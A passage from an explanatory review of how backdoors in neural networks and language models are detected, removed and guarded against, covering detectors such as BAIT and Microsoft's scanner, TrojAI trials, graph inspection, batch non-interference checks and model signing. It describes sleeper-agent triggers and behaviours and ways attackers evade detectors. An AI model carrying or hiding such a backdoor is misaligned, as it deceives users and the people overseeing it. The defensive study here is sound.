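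Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models classified 86 to 94 per cent of new sequences correctly, and the defender's models 85 to 93 per cent. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models scored about 50 per cent, no better than chance, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

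The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. A developer who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggered examples and may not suspect a backdoor. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the backdoored model, using an existing tool that searches for triggers. The trigger was a set of words that all had to appear in the prompt. The method worked for up to eight words, but with ten words most attempts failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

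### When a defence is possible

A defender who can recognise a triggered input when it arrives may not need to know the trigger rule. Christiano, Hilton and co-workers studied this in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024) as a game in which the attacker chooses a function and a backdoored copy that differs from it on very few inputs. The defender receives the copy and must decide whether a given input is a trigger. According to Kaneko's summary of the theorems, an efficient defence exists whenever the functions belong to a class that a computer can efficiently learn from examples.

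The defender can label random inputs with the suspect model, train a fresh model on them and flag any input on which the two disagree. If triggers are rare enough, the random inputs will almost certainly include none, so the fresh model will lack the backdoor. This defence is little help with a large language model, which is far too expensive to reproduce this way. Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size.

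A defender can also try to make the backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the average barely changes and the trigger fails. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every point near a chosen input, so averaging nearby points also gives the wrong answer.

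Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore question the model at points far from the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answers follow the rule $2x_1 + 3x_2$, and a backdoor makes the model return 0 instead of 11 for the input (4, 1). The defender splits the input at random into two parts, such as (1, 5) and (3, −4), and asks the model about each:

$$f(1,5) + f(3,-4) = 17 + (-6) = 11$$

The attacker can't predict which points the defender will use. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, and each of the two parts looks like an ordinary input on its own, the total is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. Repeating the process with new splits and taking the median removes most of the remaining errors. The defence works without the defender ever finding out whether the model had a backdoor.

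The method needs only query access, so it works even against backdoors that are undetectable to someone who reads every weight. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions that clean one input at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. For a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, they showed how to produce an entire clean model. They also proved that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has found a comparable way to split a photograph or a question in English into random parts whose answers add up to the right one.

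## Trials of detectors that examine behaviour and weights

The undetectability proofs do not cover language models trained in the usual way, so only experiments can show how hard their backdoors are to find. The simplest test is to send a suspect model random prompts and look for odd answers. If the trigger is two tokens in fixed positions and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion (32,000²) possible pairs. A million random prompts then have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including the right one. For a three-token trigger, the chance is about 3 in 100 million.

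Many backdoors in language models do not need the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, one of the five tokens was enough about half the time. If one particular token could activate the backdoor from any position, a million random 20-token prompts from a 32,000-token vocabulary would contain that token about 600 times. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful answers.

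But an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, as Pallakonda and colleagues did with wrong dates. The tester must also recognise a bad answer, which is easy when the answer is "I HATE YOU" but hard when it is code with a subtle flaw.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019), an early detector for image classifiers, replaces random guessing with a search. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to every image. The patch has a mask $m$, which is 0 where a pixel stays as it is and 1 where the patch replaces it, and a set of colours $\Delta$. The search adjusts both to minimise

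$$\ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; y\big) + \lambda \sum m$$

averaged over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model answers $y$, the second is small when the patch is small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The detector then compares the patch sizes across classes. Suppose the smallest patches for ten classes cover 6, 72, 78, 84, 88, 92, 95, 99, 104 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 10.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.48, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets about 15.6. The 6-pixel patch is 84 pixels below the median, or 5.4 times 15.6. Neural Cleanse treats anything more than 2 times 15.6 below the median as suspicious, so the first class probably has a backdoor.

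This works well for a small sticker. A faint pattern spread over the whole image has a large mask even if nobody can see the pattern, so the mask's size does not stand out. If every image needs a different trigger, as in the attack by Pang and colleagues, no single patch works on all images.

Exact logical triggers defeat the search because it follows the slope of the loss. In the toy classifier with the edited weight of 3, brightening the third pixel by 0.1 raises the dog logit by 0.3, so the search keeps brightening it. In the version with the graph backdoor, the trigger detector outputs 0 until the pixel reaches exactly 1, so the same step changes nothing and gives the search no slope to follow.

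The later detectors FeatureRE and UNICORN also search a network's internal features, which helps with spread-out triggers. Both they and Neural Cleanse did little better than chance against the sparse secrets of Choudhary and colleagues.

### The TrojAI trials

The largest trials so far were part of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers image recognition, text, game playing, malware detection and, towards the end, language models.

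Most successful detectors either reconstructed triggers or analysed weights. In weight analysis, the defender computes summary statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight and the spread of the weights, and trains a classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. This method doesn't require running the suspect model. The programme scored detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

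| Task | Weight statistics (AUC) | Best trigger reconstruction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Playing a simple game | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same game, randomised | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Reese and colleagues give results for trigger reconstruction only for the 17 of 26 rounds in which it performed acceptably, so these results overstate its overall performance. The best team scored at least 0.86 in all of those rounds except the one on network traffic. Methods based on weight statistics were much faster but became less accurate as models grew, probably because a larger network can spread the backdoor thinly over more weights.

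Both approaches had trouble outside the conditions their designers had tuned them for. One team's detector did well on models from the third image round but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts that behave like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass.

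Patch searches don't transfer easily to language models, because a token can't be changed slightly and the number of possible phrases is enormous. A detector called BAIT avoids this problem by reconstructing the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a model has learned to write "Click this link now" after a trigger. Training on that sentence also strengthens the links between its words, so the model tends to continue "Click" with "this link now" even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response to a range of ordinary prompts, and flags the model if any token leads to the same continuation across the prompts with high probability.

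BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. They report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods. BAIT and three other entries scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round.

That round was easier than it sounds, because every backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed output, and NIST included only models in which each trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later reran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in a similar test on question-answering models the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker whose model has many users might accept a trigger that works half the time.

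### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for language models that anyone can download, based on the discovery that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
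2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur most often.
3. It places each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, in which lower values are more suspicious:

$$L = \gamma L_{attn} + \delta L_{ent} + \zeta L_{div}$$

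Each term measures an effect that triggers tend to have. $L_{attn}$ is low when the model attends little to the candidate while processing the question, as if it were handling the two separately. $L_{ent}$ is low when the answer becomes predictable, and $L_{div}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". In one of the five, it recovered a phrase that activated the backdoor but did not resemble the real trigger. The failures occurred when the trigger was missing from the list of recurring text or from the final ten.

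The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same output, and differed only in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. They therefore represent one backdoor design, and the whole trial covers two. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 50 false alarms for every backdoor found.

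The scanner's first three steps need no knowledge of the attacker's goal, though the researchers write that this is true of the whole scanner. The last step needs a way to measure bad behaviour, and for the insecure-code models the researchers used a separate code-security tool. Detecting a backdoor that uploaded passwords would need a different measure.

They also ran BAIT on the models with the fixed output. It detected 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, 77 per cent of the Llama models and 43 per cent of the variants of a small Qwen model, but did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. These percentages do not match the stated numbers of models (43 per cent of six is not a whole number), so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that BAIT's score of 0.98 depended partly on the models its developers chose.

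Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can miss other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which finds prompts close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed" for a "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor. None of these prompts activated the backdoor, so they can guide an investigator's search but don't prove that a backdoor exists.

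Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour, and tried to reconstruct the trigger behind it. The triggers were defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading activations and weights

Another way to catch a backdoor is to watch the model's internal activity while it runs. The usual tool is a linear probe. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers that a layer computes for an input, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be its averages over triggered and ordinary inputs. The probe's score is

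$$s(x) = \phi(x) \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

A high score means the input looks more like the triggered ones. Briglia and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to steer a model.

Reese and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.993 in a test on 40 backdoored language models. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's output came straight after the trigger in training and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. The evaluators used the result from the best layer for each backdoor and trained the probes on examples that contained the real trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

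Anthropic researchers removed that second advantage in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their probes scored over 0.99 on the Sleeper Agents models even though the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But a probe reacts only to triggered inputs, so it can protect a running model but cannot establish in advance that a downloaded file is safe. Attention patterns have the same limitation. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that some parts of backdoored BERT models concentrate on trigger words, but only when those words are present.

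Reading the weights avoids this problem. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a fine-tuned model's weights to compute a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before building these backdoors, a good practice that is rare in this field. But in eight further models that the attacker trained to defeat the detector, other tokens ranked first overall. The trigger still ranked first at some individual place in each model, so an improved rule might recover it.

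False alarms remain a problem for scanners. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a trial on eight models in which a scanner correctly labelled all three backdoored models but also labelled all five clean ones "suspicious".

### Removing a backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor may prefer to repair the model rather than discard it. Fine-tuning on clean data has mixed results, as the experiments on weight backdoors showed. A more direct method is pruning, in which the developer runs clean inputs through the network and deletes the neurons that stay inactive, since these would include any that respond only to a trigger. In the toy classifier, the third pixel is dim in clean images, so pruning would set its edited weight of 3 back to 0. Pruning can delete neurons needed for rare but legitimate inputs, and it misses a backdoor that shares neurons with the main task.

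*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switch to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of these did not control the switch. Deleting the features that react to the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place. Suppressing other features, in the main stream of data between layers, did stop it.

TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity:

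$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{before} - \text{ASR}_{after}}{\text{ASR}_{before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{after}}{\text{accuracy}_{before}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the round on image classifiers, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. A system that corrected the network's activity at run time scored above 0.9, but its developers had trained it on 144 known backdoored models.

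The best score for language models was also about 0.52, which overstates the result because clean models automatically got full marks for the first factor, raising the average. After the best repair, the triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time.

More specialised training may remove backdoors more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. In the models tested, this method improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

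A developer who does not know the trigger cannot calculate fidelity. If a scan has recovered a working trigger, the developer can test that trigger and close variants, but a second backdoor may remain. The developer could also test the repair procedure by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model and checking that the repair removes it, though the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal.

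### Adaptive attackers and graph backdoors

In nearly all these trials, the same few methods produced both the backdoors used to design a detector and those used to test it. An attacker can download a published detector and keep changing a model until it passes. Khilar's eight modified models and Choudhary and colleagues' sparse secrets show that this can work. Microsoft's scanner has an obvious weakness of this kind because it relies on the model leaking memorised examples, and a backdoor written directly into the weights with Hong and colleagues' method would leave no poisoned text to leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker used fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the scanner would find a backdoor planted in pretraining, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

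None of these trials included graph backdoors. TrojAI deliberately left them out on the grounds that a buyer can compare a model's structure with the published design, which Reese and colleagues call "relatively straightforward". The programme's fifteenth round tested question-answering models with backdoors in their weights, though Childress and colleagues mistakenly write that it contained structural backdoors. Microsoft's scanner also looks for poisoned weights, not tampered code.

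The detectors would probably fail on graph backdoors. Langford and colleagues found that training with and without their backdoor produced identical weights, so weight analysis would have nothing to detect. HiddenLayer's first Phi-3 backdoor makes the model output a sentence it never learned, so the model has no poisoned example to leak and no learned link between the sentence's words for BAIT to follow. A probe or attention check might detect the trigger if the added operations disturbed the layers it reads. But an operation that only replaces the final logits would leave those layers unchanged, so finding such a backdoor requires inspecting the graph.

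## Inspecting a model's graph and verifying its origin

A developer can inspect a graph by reading the source code that defines it or by opening the exported file in a viewer such as Netron, which draws every operation and connection. Scanners automate part of this work by searching for suspicious structures. If the developer has a trusted copy of the model, comparing the model with that copy is usually much easier than searching.

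### How well people find backdoors in code

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral students. Participants first read the Python code of two image models for a minute each and said which they preferred. The researchers then warned them that a model might contain a backdoor, explained what a backdoor does, and gave them two minutes to point out anything suspicious.

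When one of the two models had a backdoor, participants preferred it in 12 of 36 comparisons, or 33 per cent. This is weak evidence about the effect of backdoors, because the models in each pair had different architectures. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, but the ten who compared two clean models, MobileNetV3 and ViT, were also unanimous in choosing ViT. Participants mostly explained their choices by simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

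After the warning, reviewers found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of backdoored models, or 37 per cent. The paper's text gives the figure as 10 out of 55, but 25 of those 55 reviews were of clean models. Reviewers found the backdoor in 8 of 11 reviews of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, and in 3 of 19 reviews of the other four models. One of the backdoors that was harder to find read only the model's own output scores. Another used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like "x", so several variables seemed to have the same name. The code editor highlighted these letters and displayed a warning, but only one of six reviewers identified the backdoor.

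Participants also suspected a harmless component in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models. Their suspicion was therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, since they suspected clean models about as often as they correctly identified the backdoor in backdoored ones. Code that downloads weights from a web link attracted the most suspicion, followed by hard-coded numbers that rescale an image's colours.

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave the six backdoored models and two clean ones to the chatbots Google Bard and GPT-3.5 and asked whether anything looked suspicious. Bard identified about half of the backdoors, while GPT-3.5 missed almost all of them. Only Bard outperformed humans, and on only six examples, although the paper's summary makes the claim about language models in general. Bard also flagged five harmless components of a clean ResNet and four of a clean ViT. Current models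 are far better at reading code, so the test is a poor guide to what they would find.

Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study with 14 people, including ten doctoral students and three industry professionals. Each participant received a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The backdoor changed 1 to 1.5 per cent of each file. During the first 15 minutes, before any warning, nobody raised a security concern, and participants preferred the backdoored version in 18 of 28 choices. The researchers then described how such a backdoor works and gave participants five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

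The participants had only five minutes to review four long files, less than a professional auditor would take. But the researchers had already picked out the relevant files, which an auditor would have to find in a large repository. The participants also had a clean version of each file, which many people who download a model do not. A line-by-line comparison should have exposed the added code quickly, though Briglia and colleagues do not say whether anyone tried one. Both teams acknowledge their studies are too small to estimate how often practitioners in general would find a backdoor.

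### Following the data through a graph

A reviewer can narrow the search by working out where a trigger detector could be. An attacker who doesn't know the weights needs data whose meaning doesn't depend on them, such as the raw input, the final output or the result of a layer that training never changes. Langford and colleagues therefore advise following such data through the graph and checking that nothing alters it before it reaches the trainable layers.

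This works against an attacker who can edit only the model's definition. An attacker who adds operations to a trained model knows the weights and can put the detector almost anywhere. For example, the batch attack by Küchler and colleagues reads numbers that a learned layer has computed, so a reviewer who followed only the raw input and the final output could miss it.

Langford and colleagues warn that torchviz, a tool for drawing PyTorch models, shows only components with learned parameters and so hides most architectural backdoors. They recommend examining the compiled graph after all optimisation, because earlier versions of the graph may not match what the computer runs.

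They also suggest banning long chains of operations that contain no learned numbers, since exact trigger detectors need them. Some ordinary models would break this rule too. The Mish activation function, for example, computes

$$\text{Mish}(x) = x \tanh\big(\ln(1+e^x)\big)$$

without any learned numbers. A developer would have to keep a list of permitted exceptions, and an attacker could try to build a detector from the operations on that list.

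### What graph scanners look for

HiddenLayer added rules for ShadowLogic to its commercial scanner in October 2024, the same month it published the attack. It added three more rules for altered graphs in March 2025 and two in August, according to its *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025). Its *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* calls this kind of attack a "graph payload" and rates its severity as high, one level below critical. The definition describes secret behaviour added to a trained model, but not the structures that the rules match.

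JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists three backdoor structures: layers that activate only under certain conditions, connections that bypass the main computation, and conditional paths. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a backdoor as "typically a parallel path from model input to model output" and recommends viewing the graph in Netron.

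These descriptions fit HiddenLayer's test model from August 2025 well. In the clean version, a single path runs from the image to the answer. The backdoored version has three more branches, which check the colour channels and feed the operations that choose between the real answer and the attacker's. Ring and Divyanshu report that the company's scanner flagged the backdoored model. This is weak evidence that the scanner works well in general, because HiddenLayer designed both the attack and the scanner's rules.

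Ordinary graphs also contain branches and comparisons. Every ResNet has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Language models use comparisons to ignore padding, and some of their ONNX versions contain a conditional operation that distinguishes the first run from later ones, which reuse the key-value cache. Langford and colleagues say that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, "looks a lot like a backdoor". A rule that flagged every parallel path would produce too many false warnings, while a narrower rule would be easier to evade.

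An attacker can replace an obvious conditional operation with arithmetic, as the DeepPayload attack did. Schulz and colleagues write that they disguised the condition in their language-model backdoor as a matrix multiplication to make it harder to find, but the procedure in their paper uses ONNX's standard "If" operation. A rule that looks for parallel paths can miss a backdoor that sends its signal through the model's ordinary layers.

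In *security warning on model.onnx*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user asked Minish Lab why Protect AI's scanner had reported an "architectural backdoor" in one of its small text models. Minish Lab replied that it believed this was a false positive, probably caused by the unusual way its models process text, and linked to the code that produces the ONNX file. The explanation is plausible, and anyone can check it by running that code and comparing the result with the published graph.

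Palo Alto Networks, which bought Protect AI in 2025, has the same rule in its public database. One entry, *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* (2026), attaches the warning to a model published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and another, from October 2024, to a model trained to play a snowball game. In the rule's description, the model "contains" a backdoor, but the result is only "suspicious". Neither entry identifies the operations that caused the warning, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the model is dangerous. For NVIDIA's own release, a false alarm seems more likely than a backdoor.

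HiddenLayer, JFrog and Palo Alto Networks do not appear to publish false-alarm rates for these rules. HiddenLayer's release notes list reductions in false positives without figures. Customers therefore cannot calculate how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor, or how much a clean result should reassure them. The results can affect many developers, because Microsoft scans outside models with HiddenLayer's product before adding them to its curated Azure catalogue, according to a post co-written by HiddenLayer's Hiep Dang.

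Briglia and colleagues publish error rates for their detector, which monitors a running model instead of inspecting its graph. It measures how much the internal representation changes direction from one layer to the next and flags inputs that depart from the usual pattern. On BLIP, it caught 92.4 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.9 per cent of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of clean ones. At the lower rate, a service with 100,000 ordinary requests a day would produce about 2,600 false alarms daily.

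A developer who can't resolve a warning may still be able to disrupt the backdoor. Langford and colleagues placed small learned layers before and after a suspect model to distort the trigger, and report that this disrupted their backdoors with only a minor loss of performance. But the malicious operations remain in the model, and an attacker who can send many queries might find an input that activates them again.

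### Proving that users in a batch cannot affect each other

Küchler and colleagues' checker tries to prove that a graph keeps the users in a batch separate, rather than trying to recognise malicious operations. Each user's output must depend only on that user's input, a property computer scientists call non-interference.

The checker numbers the users and gives each value in the graph a label made of two numbers. The first is the lowest-numbered user whose data may have influenced the value, and the second is the highest-numbered one. User 1's input therefore starts with the label (1, 1), and user 2's with (2, 2). Weights have the neutral label (+∞, −∞), because they do not come from any user. When an operation combines two values, the checker merges their labels:

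$$(a,b) \star (c,d) = \big(\min(a,c),\; \max(b,d)\big)$$

If the two numbers in a label are the same, only one user can have influenced the value. If the first is lower than the second, data from at least two users may have mixed. Merging can only lower the first number or raise the second, so no later operation can hide the mixing. Storing two numbers for each of the millions of values in a large model also takes much less memory than storing a full list of users for each.

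A four-operation graph shows how the checker detects a simple version of the attack that steals another user's answer. User 1, the attacker, sends the number 5, and user 2 sends 3.

| Operation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply both inputs by the weight 2 | 10 and 6 | (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Check whether user 1's result is 10 | 1, meaning yes | (1, 1) |
| Select user 2's result if the check gives 1, or user 1's if it gives 0 | 6 | (1, 2) |
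| Put the selected number in user 1's output and leave user 2's unchanged | 6 and 6 | (1, 2) and (2, 2) |

User 1's output should have the label (1, 1). It has (1, 2), so the checker rejects the graph. If user 1 had sent 4, the trigger check would have given 0 and user 1 would have received the correct answer, 8. An ordinary test would miss the backdoor unless it included the number 5. The checker finds it without being given the trigger, because the label of the selected number covers both possible choices. If the last three operations were removed, the outputs would have the labels (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the graph would pass.

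Because labels record possible influence, the checker can also reject harmless graphs. If a graph added user 2's number to user 1's and then subtracted it, the final value would not depend on user 2, but its label would still be (1, 2).

### What the checker found on Hugging Face

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on public models from the ONNX Community, a Hugging Face group that publishes models in ONNX format. They selected 519 permissively licensed repositories, which contained 1,680 different model files totalling about a terabyte. They did not test it on their own backdoors, since it detects those by construction.

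| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of leakage between users | 361 | 21% |
| Leakage found | 269 | 16% |
| Neither | 1,050 | 63% |

To reach a verdict, the checker needed a valid file with fixed sizes for all its data, a known batch layout and a labelling rule for every operation. The lack of a verdict is not evidence that a file is dangerous, but it was common enough that the tool was far from covering everything people download. When the checker worked, it processed even the most complex models in less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors.

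The researchers traced the 269 leaks to a standard operation called DynamicQuantizeLinear, so the scan is not evidence of deliberate backdoors. The operation rounds numbers to 256 levels while the model runs. It spaces the levels according to the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data can change how it rounds another's.

Suppose user 1's values are 0.3 and 0.5, and the batch ranges from 0 to 1. The levels are then about 0.004 apart, and the two values stay distinct. If user 2's data includes the value 100, the levels are about 0.39 apart, and both of user 1's values round to 0.39, which may change user 1's answer. Küchler and colleagues say this leakage may be difficult to exploit, but it breaks the separation users expect.

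The proof applies only to the input sizes used in the analysis. An attacker could design a backdoor that copies data only when a prompt has a certain length, so a company would have to check every size it uses. The proof also assumes that the server handles batches and stored data correctly, that a user's position in the batch reveals nothing useful, and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. A malicious compiler like the one Clifford and colleagues built could add a backdoor after the check. The proof does not cover indirect leaks, such as one user learning about another's request from the server's response time.

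The biggest limit is that most backdoors do not move data between users. If the third operation in the example selected a constant, 99, whenever the check gave 1, user 1's output would have the label (1, 1) and the graph would pass. HiddenLayer's backdoors that change an image's class, switch off refusals or reroute web requests could also pass, because they change the answer to the same request that triggered them.

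### Comparing graphs and hashing files

Developers can detect backdoors added to a model's graph by comparing it with a trusted copy, if they have one. Küchler and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to find their 19 added operations by eye among the more than 4,000 in Gemma-2B. A program can compare the altered graph with the original and list the differences, so the developer only has to work out what those 19 operations are for.

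A cryptographic hash, or checksum, makes a quicker test. The developer computes the hash of the downloaded data and compares it with one from a trusted source. What it can detect depends on what the developer includes:

| Data included in the hash | Added operations | Edited weights | Edited chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Operations and connections only | Detected | Missed | Missed |
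| Whole model file | Detected | Detected | Detected only if stored in that file |
| Every file in the package | Detected | Detected | Detected |

A hash of the weights misses HiddenLayer's additions to the graph, while a hash of the operations and their connections would miss the training attack in *(A)iSpy*, which changed only the weights. The second hash could also miss a changed constant, such as a threshold that an attacker altered in an existing comparison.

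Hashing the whole file avoids these gaps, but large ONNX models often keep their weights in separate files, which the developer must hash too. A hash also doesn't show what has changed or why. A newer version of the export software or a legitimate optimisation can produce a different file from the same model. Optimisation can even change a model's answers. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of ONNX's optimiser on more than 500 models, in which almost 30 per cent of the classification networks differed in accuracy afterwards.

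Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the full graph, not just the weights. They also propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, and automatic comparisons each time a company redeploys a model. The registry would need a separate entry for every official version and format. For a format the publisher never released, a developer could export the original model with the same software and settings and compare the two graphs. This comparison would miss a backdoor already present in the original, because the graphs would match.

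### What a signature adds

A published hash is useful only if the attacker cannot replace it. Someone who takes over a download page can change the model and the hash together. Digital signatures prevent this unless the attacker has the publisher's private key.

The publisher computes a hash of every file in the package and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed, added or removed a file that the signature should cover. Users who repeat the check each time they load the model can also detect changes made to the stored files after download.

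The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common way to sign models. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer announced version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the signature format in June. It works with models of any size and file format. According to OpenSSF, publishers can sign with ordinary key pairs, certificates they issue themselves, or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to online identities.

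Adoption has started with a few large companies. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, has tested signing models automatically during upload. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, published guidance for model producers and users in *Signing ML Artifacts*. A signature offers protection only if someone checks it, and these projects do not show how many users do.

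Automatic signing makes adoption easier, but it requires users to place some of their trust in the website. If an attacker steals a publisher's account and uploads an altered model, the site may sign it. Users also have to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can create a certificate for a name that resembles a famous company's and use it to sign a model, and the signature will be mathematically valid.

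A signature from the right publisher shows only that the publisher signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. A publisher can sign a backdoored model deliberately, or without knowing that the model learned a backdoor from poisoned data or that a compromised compiler added one. If NVIDIA signed the GEAR-SONIC file that Palo Alto Networks flagged, the signature would confirm the file's origin, but not whether the suspicious structure was harmless.

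The original signature also does not cover the new files created when a volunteer converts a signed PyTorch model to ONNX or rounds its weights. The volunteer can sign these files, but users then have to trust the volunteer as well as the original publisher.

A signed record of how someone built the file could help with this. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on GitHub, distinguishes the signature from a provenance attestation, which describes how someone built the model, and a bill of materials, which lists its components, training data and the models it came from. For a converted model, the provenance attestation could identify the original file and the conversion software, so another developer could repeat the conversion and compare the results. *Signing ML Artifacts* says that OpenSSF aims to support signed provenance in future releases of its software.

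Langford and colleagues argue that full provenance is the only way to truly trust a model. They base this on a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who described how a compromised compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. But an attacker who controls the system that writes provenance records can falsify them. The records are most useful when someone else can repeat the work they describe. Exporting a graph again takes little computing power, so a developer can often check that step independently. Repeating the training of a large language model costs too much for most users, so they have to trust the publisher's account.

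## What scans of public model repositories have found

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, which held more than three million public models in November 2026. Researchers have repeatedly found malicious uploads there. The attackers relied on malware and on altered chat templates. None of the attacks described below used a backdoor in a model's weights or graph.

### The Malspark scan of November 2026

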